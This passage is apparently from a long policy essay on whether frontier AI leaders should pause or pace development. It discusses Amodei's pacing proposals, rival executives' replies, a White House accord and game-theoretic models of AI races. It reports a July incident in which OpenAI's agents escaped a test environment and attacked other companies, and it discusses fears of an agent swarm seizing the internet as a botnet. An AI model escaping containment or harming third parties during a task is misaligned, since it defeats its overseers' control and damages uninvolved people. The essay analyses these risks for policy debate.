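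By the summer, some proposals described how the reassurance might work. In July Hassabis suggested that the United States set up a standards body to which companies would give new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier labs could coordinate a "slowdown", Semafor reported. According to Huamani, Hassabis wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves, and thought the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could afford good staff and enough computing power. This plan wouldn't require every company and country to agree, but it would achieve far less than such an agreement because the labs would slow down only after somebody had found a serious danger.

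In an interview with *The Economist* that summer, Musk suggested that the heads of the major labs meet to discuss safety and that competitors get a week or two to test each other's new models. He thought rivals would understand the models better than officials would, and would have "an incentive to keep the others honest". The proposal makes clever use of distrust, because a company that suspects its competitors will inspect their models closely. But testing a finished model does little to reveal whether its developer is secretly training a bigger one, which is what a company would most want to know during a pause.

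### Amodei's three steps

A few days before Amodei published his essay, OpenAI set out its position in a post by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other frontier labs with or without government support. He also said it would argue for international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", even if this slowed the progress of its own models. Because it includes stopping, this position is broader, on paper, than anything the company heads endorsed that Saturday. But Lehane promised that OpenAI would advocate a way of making the decision, and did not say what it thought the decision should be.

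In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind over the previous few months. One was recursive self-improvement, which he said had drastically accelerated progress since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other was the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. He argued that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he thought every frontier company should act as if the July escape had happened to it.

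Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to host embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR and give them ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as how the finished models behaved. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever other companies did, and called on governments to require it of them.

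The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. He did not insist on taking the steps in order, but he accepted that without the third, America's lead over China limits how much the democracies can slow down.

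The first step is the most important for addressing the reasons based on distrust. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any commitment to pace. If the same kind of evaluator worked inside every lab, each company could learn from someone other than its rivals whether those rivals were keeping to an agreed speed. That would largely answer the objection that nobody can check compliance, though only for companies that let the evaluators in.

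Admitting evaluators does not itself slow progress, however. The limits on progress come in the second and third steps, which depend on other companies and governments, so Amodei's promise of openness is unconditional, but his offer to slow down is not. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Somebody who believes the rival-wins argument would naturally design a plan this way, so the essay is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a commercial loss to slow down.

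The day after the essay appeared, Amodei explained in a CBS interview how the steps might fit together. The evaluators could report how fast a company could go without outpacing them, which could help set a maximum speed, according to *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese account of the interview by 龙. Once several companies had evaluators, the companies could agree on safety standards for releases and perhaps on how often to release models, but Amodei wanted the government to take part in those discussions.

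### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed to

About an hour after Amodei published his essay, Musk shared it on X with the words "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Berkowitz records that at 7 p.m., nine hours after publication, Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward". None of them endorsed a pause, because pacing, as Amodei uses the term, lets training continue.

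The three replies varied in how specific they were. Musk's applied to the whole essay but contained no specific promise. Grech (2026), in the personal newsletter *Dario Is Right*, remarked that Musk gave up nothing by writing the three words, which is fair, although Musk had been warning about AI for much longer than most of his competitors. Altman called the commitment to independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same". With that promise, OpenAI joined Anthropic in the first step, but Altman gave no figure for how much slower its models should improve.

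Altman explained that by pacing he meant progress that would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. He thought pacing was well worth them. Huamani reports that he also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". If he meant competition among American companies, this notably limits the argument that a rival would otherwise win, since a company could not excuse a reckless decision by saying that a competitor was about to make it. The phrase could also refer to pressure on America to stay ahead of other countries, which would make the claim even stronger. On either reading, what the statement rules out largely depends on what Altman counts as reckless.

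Hassabis was the most guarded. He thought the direction "correct for meeting this critical moment" but added that "the details need working through". Those details include how much to slow down, who decides, and what happens to a company that refuses. He had stopped running Google DeepMind five weeks earlier. Berkowitz counted his message when reporting that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, but his approval as the lab's chair does not bind Google to slow down.

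Berkowitz also offered a less flattering explanation for the sudden agreement. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. Publicly putting safety ahead of growth might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. That could well explain why so many leaders spoke on the same day, but it explains less well why Hassabis and Amodei had said much the same at Davos eight months earlier.

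The leaders wanted the government's help, but President Trump rejected pacing almost immediately. During a visit to Ireland, he said that it would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Grech. His refusal was a serious setback for the second step, which Amodei had said would partly depend on government support. It also left the leaders untested, because they could now carry on whether or not their offers had been sincere.

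### The case against coordinating

Zuckerberg replied on Tuesday 15 September. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote, or agents that don't do what they ask, so labs have a strong natural incentive to fix these problems (quoted in Kitson (2026), *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He also pointed to liability. If customers and liability give every company the motive to set a safe pace, and each has the responsibility and the means to do so, an agreement between them would add little.

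Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg objected to AI companies slowing down or pausing as an industry. He thought individual firms could pause development over safety concerns, and that demand would push them to make their products safe.

Zuckerberg thinks customers will favour the safer product. If he is right, the rival-wins argument is weak, because it assumes that a company which slows down for safety loses its place to one which doesn't. Amodei partly agrees. The Race to the Top relies on what he calls "market-like forces" to spread good practices, and he says these forces are stronger than people realise. But he also thinks that commercial competition creates a real race to the bottom. Unlike Zuckerberg, he thinks the market won't reward enough caution without help.

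One reason to side with Amodei is that customers punish a product for harm they notice and care about, but in the July incident OpenAI's agents attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task. A customer might be satisfied with an agent that completes a job at a stranger's expense, at least until the stranger takes legal action.

Liability is meant for exactly this kind of harm, so it makes Zuckerberg's case stronger than market forces alone would. But the threat of damages works best when the company could afford to pay them, and a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage might bankrupt its maker. In the worst cases that researchers such as Coxon describe, nobody would be left to sue. Amodei later wrote that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he disagreed with people who thought liability was enough by itself. Mowshowitz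 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees, because "the incentives do not line up." Zuckerberg could still reply that this supports better liability law or mandatory insurance, but not obviously an agreement among competitors on how fast to go.

Huang relies on the market even more heavily. He has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident it is releasing something the market would appreciate. The two statements are consistent if he means that a company should develop quickly and be choosy about what it sells. He thinks that innovation and safety do not conflict and that, because market forces are already at work, "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations"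 (quoted by Huamani).

This check applies only at release, which seems too late for some of the dangers under discussion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a closed test environment before any customer could reject them. Embarrassment might make the company test more carefully next time, as Huang might say, but the market would still be correcting the failure after it happened. That is usually good enough for an ordinary software fault, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm would do too much damage for anyone to rely on learning from it afterward.

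Zuckerberg and Huang hold that a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary whether or not other companies would keep to it, so their arguments do not rest on distrust. They would have the same reasons to object even if every frontier company, Chinese ones included, agreed to slow down tomorrow and let inspectors confirm it. Embedded evaluators might reassure Altman about Amodei, but only evidence that companies acting separately are not careful enough could show Zuckerberg that he needs an agreement with either of them.

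Zuckerberg and Huang's position matters even to leaders who want to coordinate. Meta trains frontier models, so if it stays out of an agreement, the companies inside have a competitor that has promised nothing, and they could cite Meta as a reason not to slow down. Zuckerberg's refusal gives the other leaders a reason for distrust, even though distrust is not his own reason for refusing. Huang's influence is different because Nvidia sells chips to the developers and makes money when they expand.

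Nadella is somewhere between the two camps. He wrote that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and remains under human control, and that Microsoft welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). He also liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he insisted that the matter "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needed broad representation from across the industry, different countries and academic fields, as Huamani reports.

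Nadella worries that a few leading labs would be setting the speed of a technology that everyone else depends on. This concern would remain, and might even grow, if they all kept their agreement perfectly. Microsoft has an obvious interest in not being left out of such a group, but the concern is reasonable, because a slowdown organised by the companies already in front could protect their position as well as the public. Wider representation is one way to guard against that, but an agreement among many countries and institutions would take much longer to reach than one among four or five labs, and Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months.

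### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the idea a conspiracy, Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House. Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and Pichai attended, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

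The accord sets out four layers of oversight and includes both internal and outside audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Zuckerberg spoke there in favour of the audits and controls, and stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended. His support is consistent with his post of two weeks earlier, because a company can accept audits without agreeing to match its competitors' pace. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

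The agreement was a much less encouraging response to his call for pacing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". "Police yourselves" is a little harsh, since the agreement includes outside audits, but "press ahead" is hard to reconcile with slowing down.

The meeting brought together many of the people the leaders had said they were waiting for, including the government, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies reached an agreement about inspection. The host had publicly rejected pacing and was unlikely to propose it, so the outcome doesn't show that the companies turned down a chance to slow down together. The accord does show that companies that disagree about pacing can agree to let auditors in, at least when the commitment is voluntary. If those audits turn out to be thorough,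 they could supply some of the verification that a later agreement on pace would need.

### Infeasible and undesirable

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He thought it was time to go further and gave an early outline of a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole.

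He wanted this law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic also took some first steps along these lines without waiting for Congress.

An agreement among competitors works only if each company believes the others will keep it, and it cannot bind a company that refuses to join. A law would cover Meta whether or not Zuckerberg thought it necessary, and a company that suspected a rival of cheating could leave the matter to the authorities. A law is probably the most direct remedy available for distrust between American companies. But Congress would have to be willing to pass it and the president to sign it, and it would not by itself restrain companies in other countries.

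Even this law would not amount to a pause, which Amodei still considered "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause is infeasible if people could not start or sustain one, which depends mostly on what others would do. It is undesirable if the world would be worse off for having one, which could be true even if everybody were ready to stop. Someone who objects only that a pause is infeasible should therefore welcome a way to make it work, but someone who thinks it undesirable has no reason to look for one.

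None of the three reasons Amodei attached to the phrase (authoritarian states, the benefits, and his belief that AI can be built safely) directly shows that a pause is infeasible. He addressed feasibility at Davos, where he said an agreement with adversaries would be hard to enforce, and in the third step of his September essay, where he raised the difficulty of checking compliance. The reason about authoritarian states explains why a pause that left them out would be undesirable, but it would no longer apply if they joined and kept their word.

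The second half of the phrase rests on the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely, because both would still count against a pause that everyone observed. The benefits are personal for Amodei. He told CBS in the September interview that his father died of hepatitis C a few years before a new drug raised the cure rate from about 40% to 95%. According to 龙, he rejected a complete ban on superintelligence, of the kind Sanders had proposed, in a separate answer because it would mean never getting the medical breakthroughs.

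This is a strong objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a pause of a year or two. A temporary pause would delay the breakthroughs without preventing them, and so would pacing, which Amodei supports. Both would harm people who fall ill during the delay. The benefits would count decisively against a pause only if a moderate delay were acceptable and a slightly longer one were not, and Amodei has not said where he would draw that line.

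Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely does not rule out a pause either. If safe development needs more time, a pause might provide it. He would presumably answer that developers learn about safety by working on increasingly capable models, so they would learn less from a complete halt than from a slower advance. That is plausible for a long pause but less convincing for a short one, given that in September he described today's models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

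Mowshowitz more directly criticises Amodei's belief that good choices can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it, and has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The complaint about the lack of argument is fair, because the essay offers Anthropic's record as support but doesn't argue that methods which work on current models will work on much stronger ones. Amodei's need for the belief is not evidence that it is false or that he holds it insincerely. But if it is false, most of the case against a pause fails, and Amodei says Anthropic would then stop.

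A week after the essay, Amodei seemed to put less weight on the claim that a halt is undesirable. He said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but questioned whether such an agreement could last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He preferred a broader set of measures to slow development worldwide, including national regulation and chip export controls. His statement is weaker than Hassabis's "I think so" and is not a promise to pause, but it does imply that a halt is not undesirable in all circumstances. For a short halt, at least, Amodei's main doubt seems to be whether other governments would join and keep to it.

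## Would these arguments justify carrying on?

The heads of the AI companies may sincerely believe what they say about their rivals and still be wrong to carry on. A careful company that stays in the race might keep a worse one from winning, but it also gives that rival more reason to hurry. The argument that a worse company would otherwise win justifies carrying on only if the first effect is larger than the second.

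### The arithmetic

Suppose there are two companies, a careful one (A) and a less careful one (B), and whichever builds very powerful AI first determines whether there is a disaster. Let q be the chance that A comes first if it continues, pA the risk of disaster if A comes first, and pB the risk if B does. Let r be the risk that competition adds by making both companies hurry.

If A stops, B comes first without having to hurry, and the risk is simply pB. If A continues, the risk is q × pA + (1 − q) × pB + r. So continuing is safer only if

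q(pB − pA) > r

Suppose A and B are equally likely to come first, and the risk of disaster is 10% if A does and 20% if B does. If A stops, the risk is 20%. If A continues, the risk is 15% plus whatever the hurry adds, so continuing is safer only if the hurry adds less than 5 percentage points. With four evenly matched companies instead of two, A's chance of coming first falls to 25% and the margin falls to 2.5 points. If A is exactly as dangerous as B, any risk added by the hurry makes continuing more dangerous than stopping.

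A leader who relies on the argument therefore has to believe that his company could well come first, that the likely alternative is much more dangerous, and that his company's presence does little to speed up the others. He also has to accept my example's assumption that whichever company comes first determines the outcome.

### What coming first would settle

That assumption is doubtful. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists four ways a race to superintelligence could end. Somebody "wins" in only one of them, by developing a powerful system and then stopping everyone else from doing so, and the essay questions how anyone would manage that.

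If A comes first but cannot stop B, the world faces both risks. In the example, a 10% risk from A followed by a 20% risk from B makes 28% in all, which is worse than B alone. A's coming first would make the world safer only if it cut B's later risk below about 11%. Pachocki's argument about defences is, in effect, that a leading developer could reduce later risks in roughly this way. If Anthropic kept its promise to use a clear lead to slow down, it might instead lower pA, but it would also give B time to catch up.

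In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) drops the assumption altogether. In Gan's model, every lab adds to a shared danger as it develops its models, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Three equally dangerous labs racing at full speed run a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario rather than from data. If one of them slows almost to a halt, the other two slow down a little and the risk falls to 57%. By Gan's formula, about 14 points of that 18-point drop come from having one fewer source of danger.

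Gan stresses that this reduction is small compared with the effect of a rule that slowed all three labs equally, which would cut the risk to 6%. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling the pace of AI, warns that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer", but in Gan's model the world does become slightly safer.

Gan assumes that the labs are equally dangerous. If the lab that stopped were the most careful one, its absence would remove less danger. Gan also finds that rivals may speed up if one lab holds back when the commercial prize is small compared with what each company would keep anyway.

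Which picture is right probably depends on the kind of danger. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July even though OpenAI had not won the race, and the botnet Amodei fears could come from any developer with a capable enough model. These risks add up across companies, so having one fewer company reduces the total. The argument that a rival would win instead fits a danger that arrives once, with the first superintelligence, and cannot be undone.

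### How much worse the rival is

Nobody has measured the gap between pA and pB. Leaders can point to differences in published policies, or to Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators before anyone required it. These are reasons to expect some gap, but they are weak evidence of its size. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's escape, though less severe.

It also matters which rival would take A's place. If Anthropic stopped, its staff and customers would not all go to the most reckless company. Suppose one reckless rival carries a 30% risk but has a one-in-ten chance of coming first if A stops, and the other rivals carry a 12% risk. Then pB is just under 14%. With pA at 10% and q at 25%, A can justify continuing only if the hurry it causes adds less than one percentage point to the overall risk.

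A leader can widen the gap by counting more outcomes as disasters. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on competition between states, gives an example in which the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States goes ahead only because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Somebody who thought extinction much worse could accept both probabilities and decide not to build it.

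### How much the race adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of where r comes from. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

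The teams also feel some degree of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that fraction is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. With two teams, halving e to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero.

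So if one of three teams withdrew, the risk would fall by 17 points, far more than the margin in any of the examples above. But this depends heavily on μ. If μ were 3 instead of 1, skill would count for more and cutting corners for less, so three teams would take full precautions and a withdrawal would not change the risk. The model explains how competition can produce danger, but it doesn't measure how much it produces among real companies.

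"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build AI in which teams cut more corners on safety when they have more enmity, defined as how bad they think it would be for a rival to win. A leader who says he must stay in the race because it would be terrible for a competitor to get there first is therefore also giving a reason to expect him to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted clauses about less careful rivals that would permit something similar. The clauses are evidence that the companies expected such pressure, but not that they have given in to it.

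Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race by analysing the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took the player forward one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%. Their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

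The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to choose the unsafe move after an opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. This fits the idea of a ratchet, but they found it only after their planned tests had failed. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment could not measure r, which is how much more safely people would have played without one.

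Competition may also improve safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that it will encourage considerable spending on safety for many types of accident, but argues that frontier companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to prevent catastrophes. If so, r is largest for the disasters that worry people most. Amodei's Race to the Top would make r smaller, or even negative, if Anthropic's example did more to improve its competitors' safety than its presence did to hurry them. This is the best reply available to a careful company, and Anthropic could support it by showing which practices its rivals adopted because of its example.

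### "Someone else will do it"

Musk later said he joined the race because AI would happen with or without him. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of defence in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". In the authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), his main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses it. Glover points out that a hired killer or a torturer could say the same. Most of us would not take the excuse seriously from them, but he thinks it is very hard to refute if we judge actions by their consequences.

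Glover doesn't think we can answer this argument by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include all the relevant facts. Here, that means asking what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. It would still make no difference.

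Glover finds it more promising to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses could do something useful instead, and his refusal might make colleagues think less of weapons work. If he takes the job, he can still campaign against weapons work, but he will look like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that these effects might not outweigh the other considerations for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. He contrasts him with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with others could matter enormously.

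The head of a frontier AI company is much more like Russell. If Amodei or Altman stopped, governments and other companies' employees would notice, and some of them might act differently. Karnofsky worries that they would dismiss the decision as crying wolf, but that is also a claim about side effects. So a leader this prominent cannot assume that stopping would change only which company comes first.

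Glover also discusses the weaker excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch and later feel guilty. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of any one bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

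Anthropic made a similar argument in its 2025 footnote. If several developers reason like this, their small additions could make a large total. An addition can also look small only because the problem is so big. Glover calls this a "size illusion", according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course. One percentage point of risk to eight billion lives equals 80 million deaths on average.

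### When the other company might stop too

A joint pause changes the calculation, because A no longer has to assume that B will continue. Suppose that the outcomes have these values to A, again purely for illustration, and that B's situation is the same:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **A continues** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

A's best choice depends partly on whether continuing alone is worth 3 or 5. If p is A's confidence that B will pause, pausing is worth 4p to A on average. If continuing alone is worth 3, continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, on average. Pausing is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p is above two-thirds. This is an assurance game, in which A and B can both do best by pausing if they trust each other enough.

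If continuing alone is worth 5, continuing is worth 3p + 2. Even when A is certain that B will pause, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing, so no amount of trust is enough to make A pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 2 for breaking the pause would reduce the 5 to 3, and pausing would then be better for A whenever p is above two-thirds.

A leader who says "I would stop if they did" is claiming to be in the first game, because in the second he would rather carry on even if they stopped. If he carries on, he also implies that he doesn't trust his rivals enough to meet the threshold. Such distrust is easier to believe when there are several rivals. If three rivals decide independently and a single cheat would spoil the pause, A needs to be about 87% confident in each of them.

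Askell, Brundage and Hadfield worked out the general form of this threshold in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three were at OpenAI. They used "cooperation" to mean investing enough in safety, but the same algebra applies to pausing. They show that trust is only one of five things that make cooperation more likely. The others are a better outcome when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that exploits the others, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates.

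In the first game, raising the value of pausing alone from 0 to 1 lowers the trust A needs from two-thirds to a half. The higher value might be realistic, since Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and sometimes do better. Lowering the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 has the same effect, so a frightening accident that made racing look worse could make a pause easier to agree on. Neither change would solve the prisoner's dilemma, but repeated dealings might, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later.

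The required level of trust depends on the chosen payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* also treats the race between states as an assurance game, but gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those values, 11% confidence that the other side will hold back would be enough. So we can use the algebra to see which facts matter, but not to work out how much trust real companies need.

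Which game the companies are in depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose that winning alone is worth 6 if nothing goes wrong, and that a disaster is worth 0, the same as being left behind. Continuing alone is then worth more than the 4 for a joint pause only if the risk of disaster is below one in three. If a disaster is worth −10, the threshold falls to one in eight. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about states. A mutual pause can be in a government's own interest if it thinks losing control would be bad enough compared with losing the race. Otherwise, when the two sides are nearly level, both race. They emphasise that the choice depends on how large each side believes the danger to be.

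This makes it harder for a leader to describe the danger as extreme and also claim to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. He could do both if he thought only his own company would be safe, but then he would again have to defend a large gap between pA and pB.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, responded to Amodei's September essay with a model in which two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In their main analysis, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, either racing or pacing is possible when it is intermediate, and pacing but not racing is stable when it is high. Faster progress on safety favours pacing, so the outcome depends partly on whether anybody knows how to use the extra time.

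Gan is more pessimistic and concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But in Gan's model labs choose a fixed share of computing power for research, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then works out how strong competition must be to explain that share. This is a reasonable way to build a scenario, but it doesn't show whether Altman or Amodei would cheat on a joint pause.

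The models also give different results on openness. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 67% risk instead of 50%, because a team takes more chances when it can see a rival close behind. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Armstrong's teams have no agreement to protect. Embedded evaluators who reported on each company's progress might therefore help companies keep to a joint pause, but without a pause, the same information could make the race more dangerous.

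A pause may also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which concerns agreements between countries, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause. A country that secretly broke the agreement would therefore succeed faster in the third year than in the first, leaving the other side less time to respond.

### When every company makes the argument

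The inequality assumes that A is right about its own risk. Suppose instead that A and B are equally dangerous, at 15% each, but each believes that its own risk is 10% and the other's is 20%. Both know that the race adds 4 percentage points. Each company calculates that continuing will reduce the risk from 20% to 19%, so both continue. Both leaders are sincere and have done the sum correctly, but the risk of disaster is now 19%, and it would have been 15% if either had stopped.

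The companies have also made each other's argument come true. Each continues because the others will, which makes it the "someone else" in their excuse. Glover calls this sort of process a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which people sell because others are selling. Askell and colleagues give a related warning about their own method, which treats companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not find that assumption plausible, and they caution that making it "can be self-fulfilling".

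The objection predates the present dispute. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, argued that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes "self-fulfilling cycles", in which people use talk of competition to justify behaviour that makes everyone less secure. The argument can also lead people to start rival companies, as it did with Anthropic's founders and later Musk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually increase the danger.

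A company head could reply that this objection does not tell him what to do. He can't make the other companies drop the argument, and while they keep using it, his premise is true. This reply is fair in a prisoner's dilemma but much weaker in an assurance game, where each company keeps racing because it expects the others to. So the objection applies most strongly to the leaders who say they would stop if others did. By their own account, each time they publicly predict that nobody will stop, they give their rivals another reason to continue.

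Still, not every competitor is racing because of what the others say. Given Zuckerberg's reasons, Meta would probably carry on even if Altman and Amodei stopped talking about competition. As for states, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether a race to human-level AI has really begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying that it is.

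## How much of the refusal rests on China?

Amodei's case against a joint pause now rests almost entirely on China. On 6 December 2026 he wrote on X that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought the chances were "very low", particularly of sustaining a pause for long, but added that "we should try". His words are firmer than EconoTimes's paraphrase, which was that a temporary halt could be worth considering, and they go at least as far as Hassabis's "I think so" at Davos.

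The other company heads have tied their positions less closely to China. Hassabis named China when he explained why he had not signed the 2023 letter, and his answer at Davos assumed that every country had joined, so it would not commit him to a pause if China stayed out. Musk's "Dario is right" applied to the whole essay, including its passages about China, and Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing, but neither reply shows how much weight he gives to China. Zuckerberg relies on customers and liability, neither of which depends on China.

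### From rival companies to a rival state

When Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic, they were worried about a rival AI company. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned a rogue state only as an example in its emergency exception. Washington, however, had already seen China as the rival for some time. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise, partly because it believed that whichever country built artificial general intelligence first would dominate irreversibly.

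Amodei was writing about competition with China well before anyone was pressing him to slow down. In the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2025, Amodei (2025) argued that the United States had to lead the world in AI to preserve its national security, and that because China was trying to catch up, America needed "proactive development efforts and strong export controls". That December Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Both were arguing for keeping a lead rather than explaining why a company could not stop.

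At Davos a month later, Amodei cited China again, this time to explain why the companies could not just slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic singled out the United States and China as the countries whose companies would have to stop together (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). By September, China had become a limit on how much American companies could slow down.

Rival companies remained part of the argument. In February, a month after Davos, Kaplan cited "competitors" to explain why Anthropic could not keep its promise to pause alone. Anthropic fears that another company might be careless, and that company could in principle remove the fear by being careful. But Amodei would fear a Chinese lead even if Chinese developers took every precaution. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage of the September essay in which he says that projects associated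 with the Communist Party would run risks American companies are preventing. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he adds, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei objects to the Chinese government controlling the technology. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of him, quotes an earlier piece in which he described China as "currently autocratic" and as running a high-tech surveillance state. An inspector could reassure him about a Chinese laboratory's safety practices, but not about the government. He could therefore accept a pause in which both countries stop, but would have no reason to accept one in which only America stops, even if China were demonstrably careful.

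### The lead as a limit on slowing down

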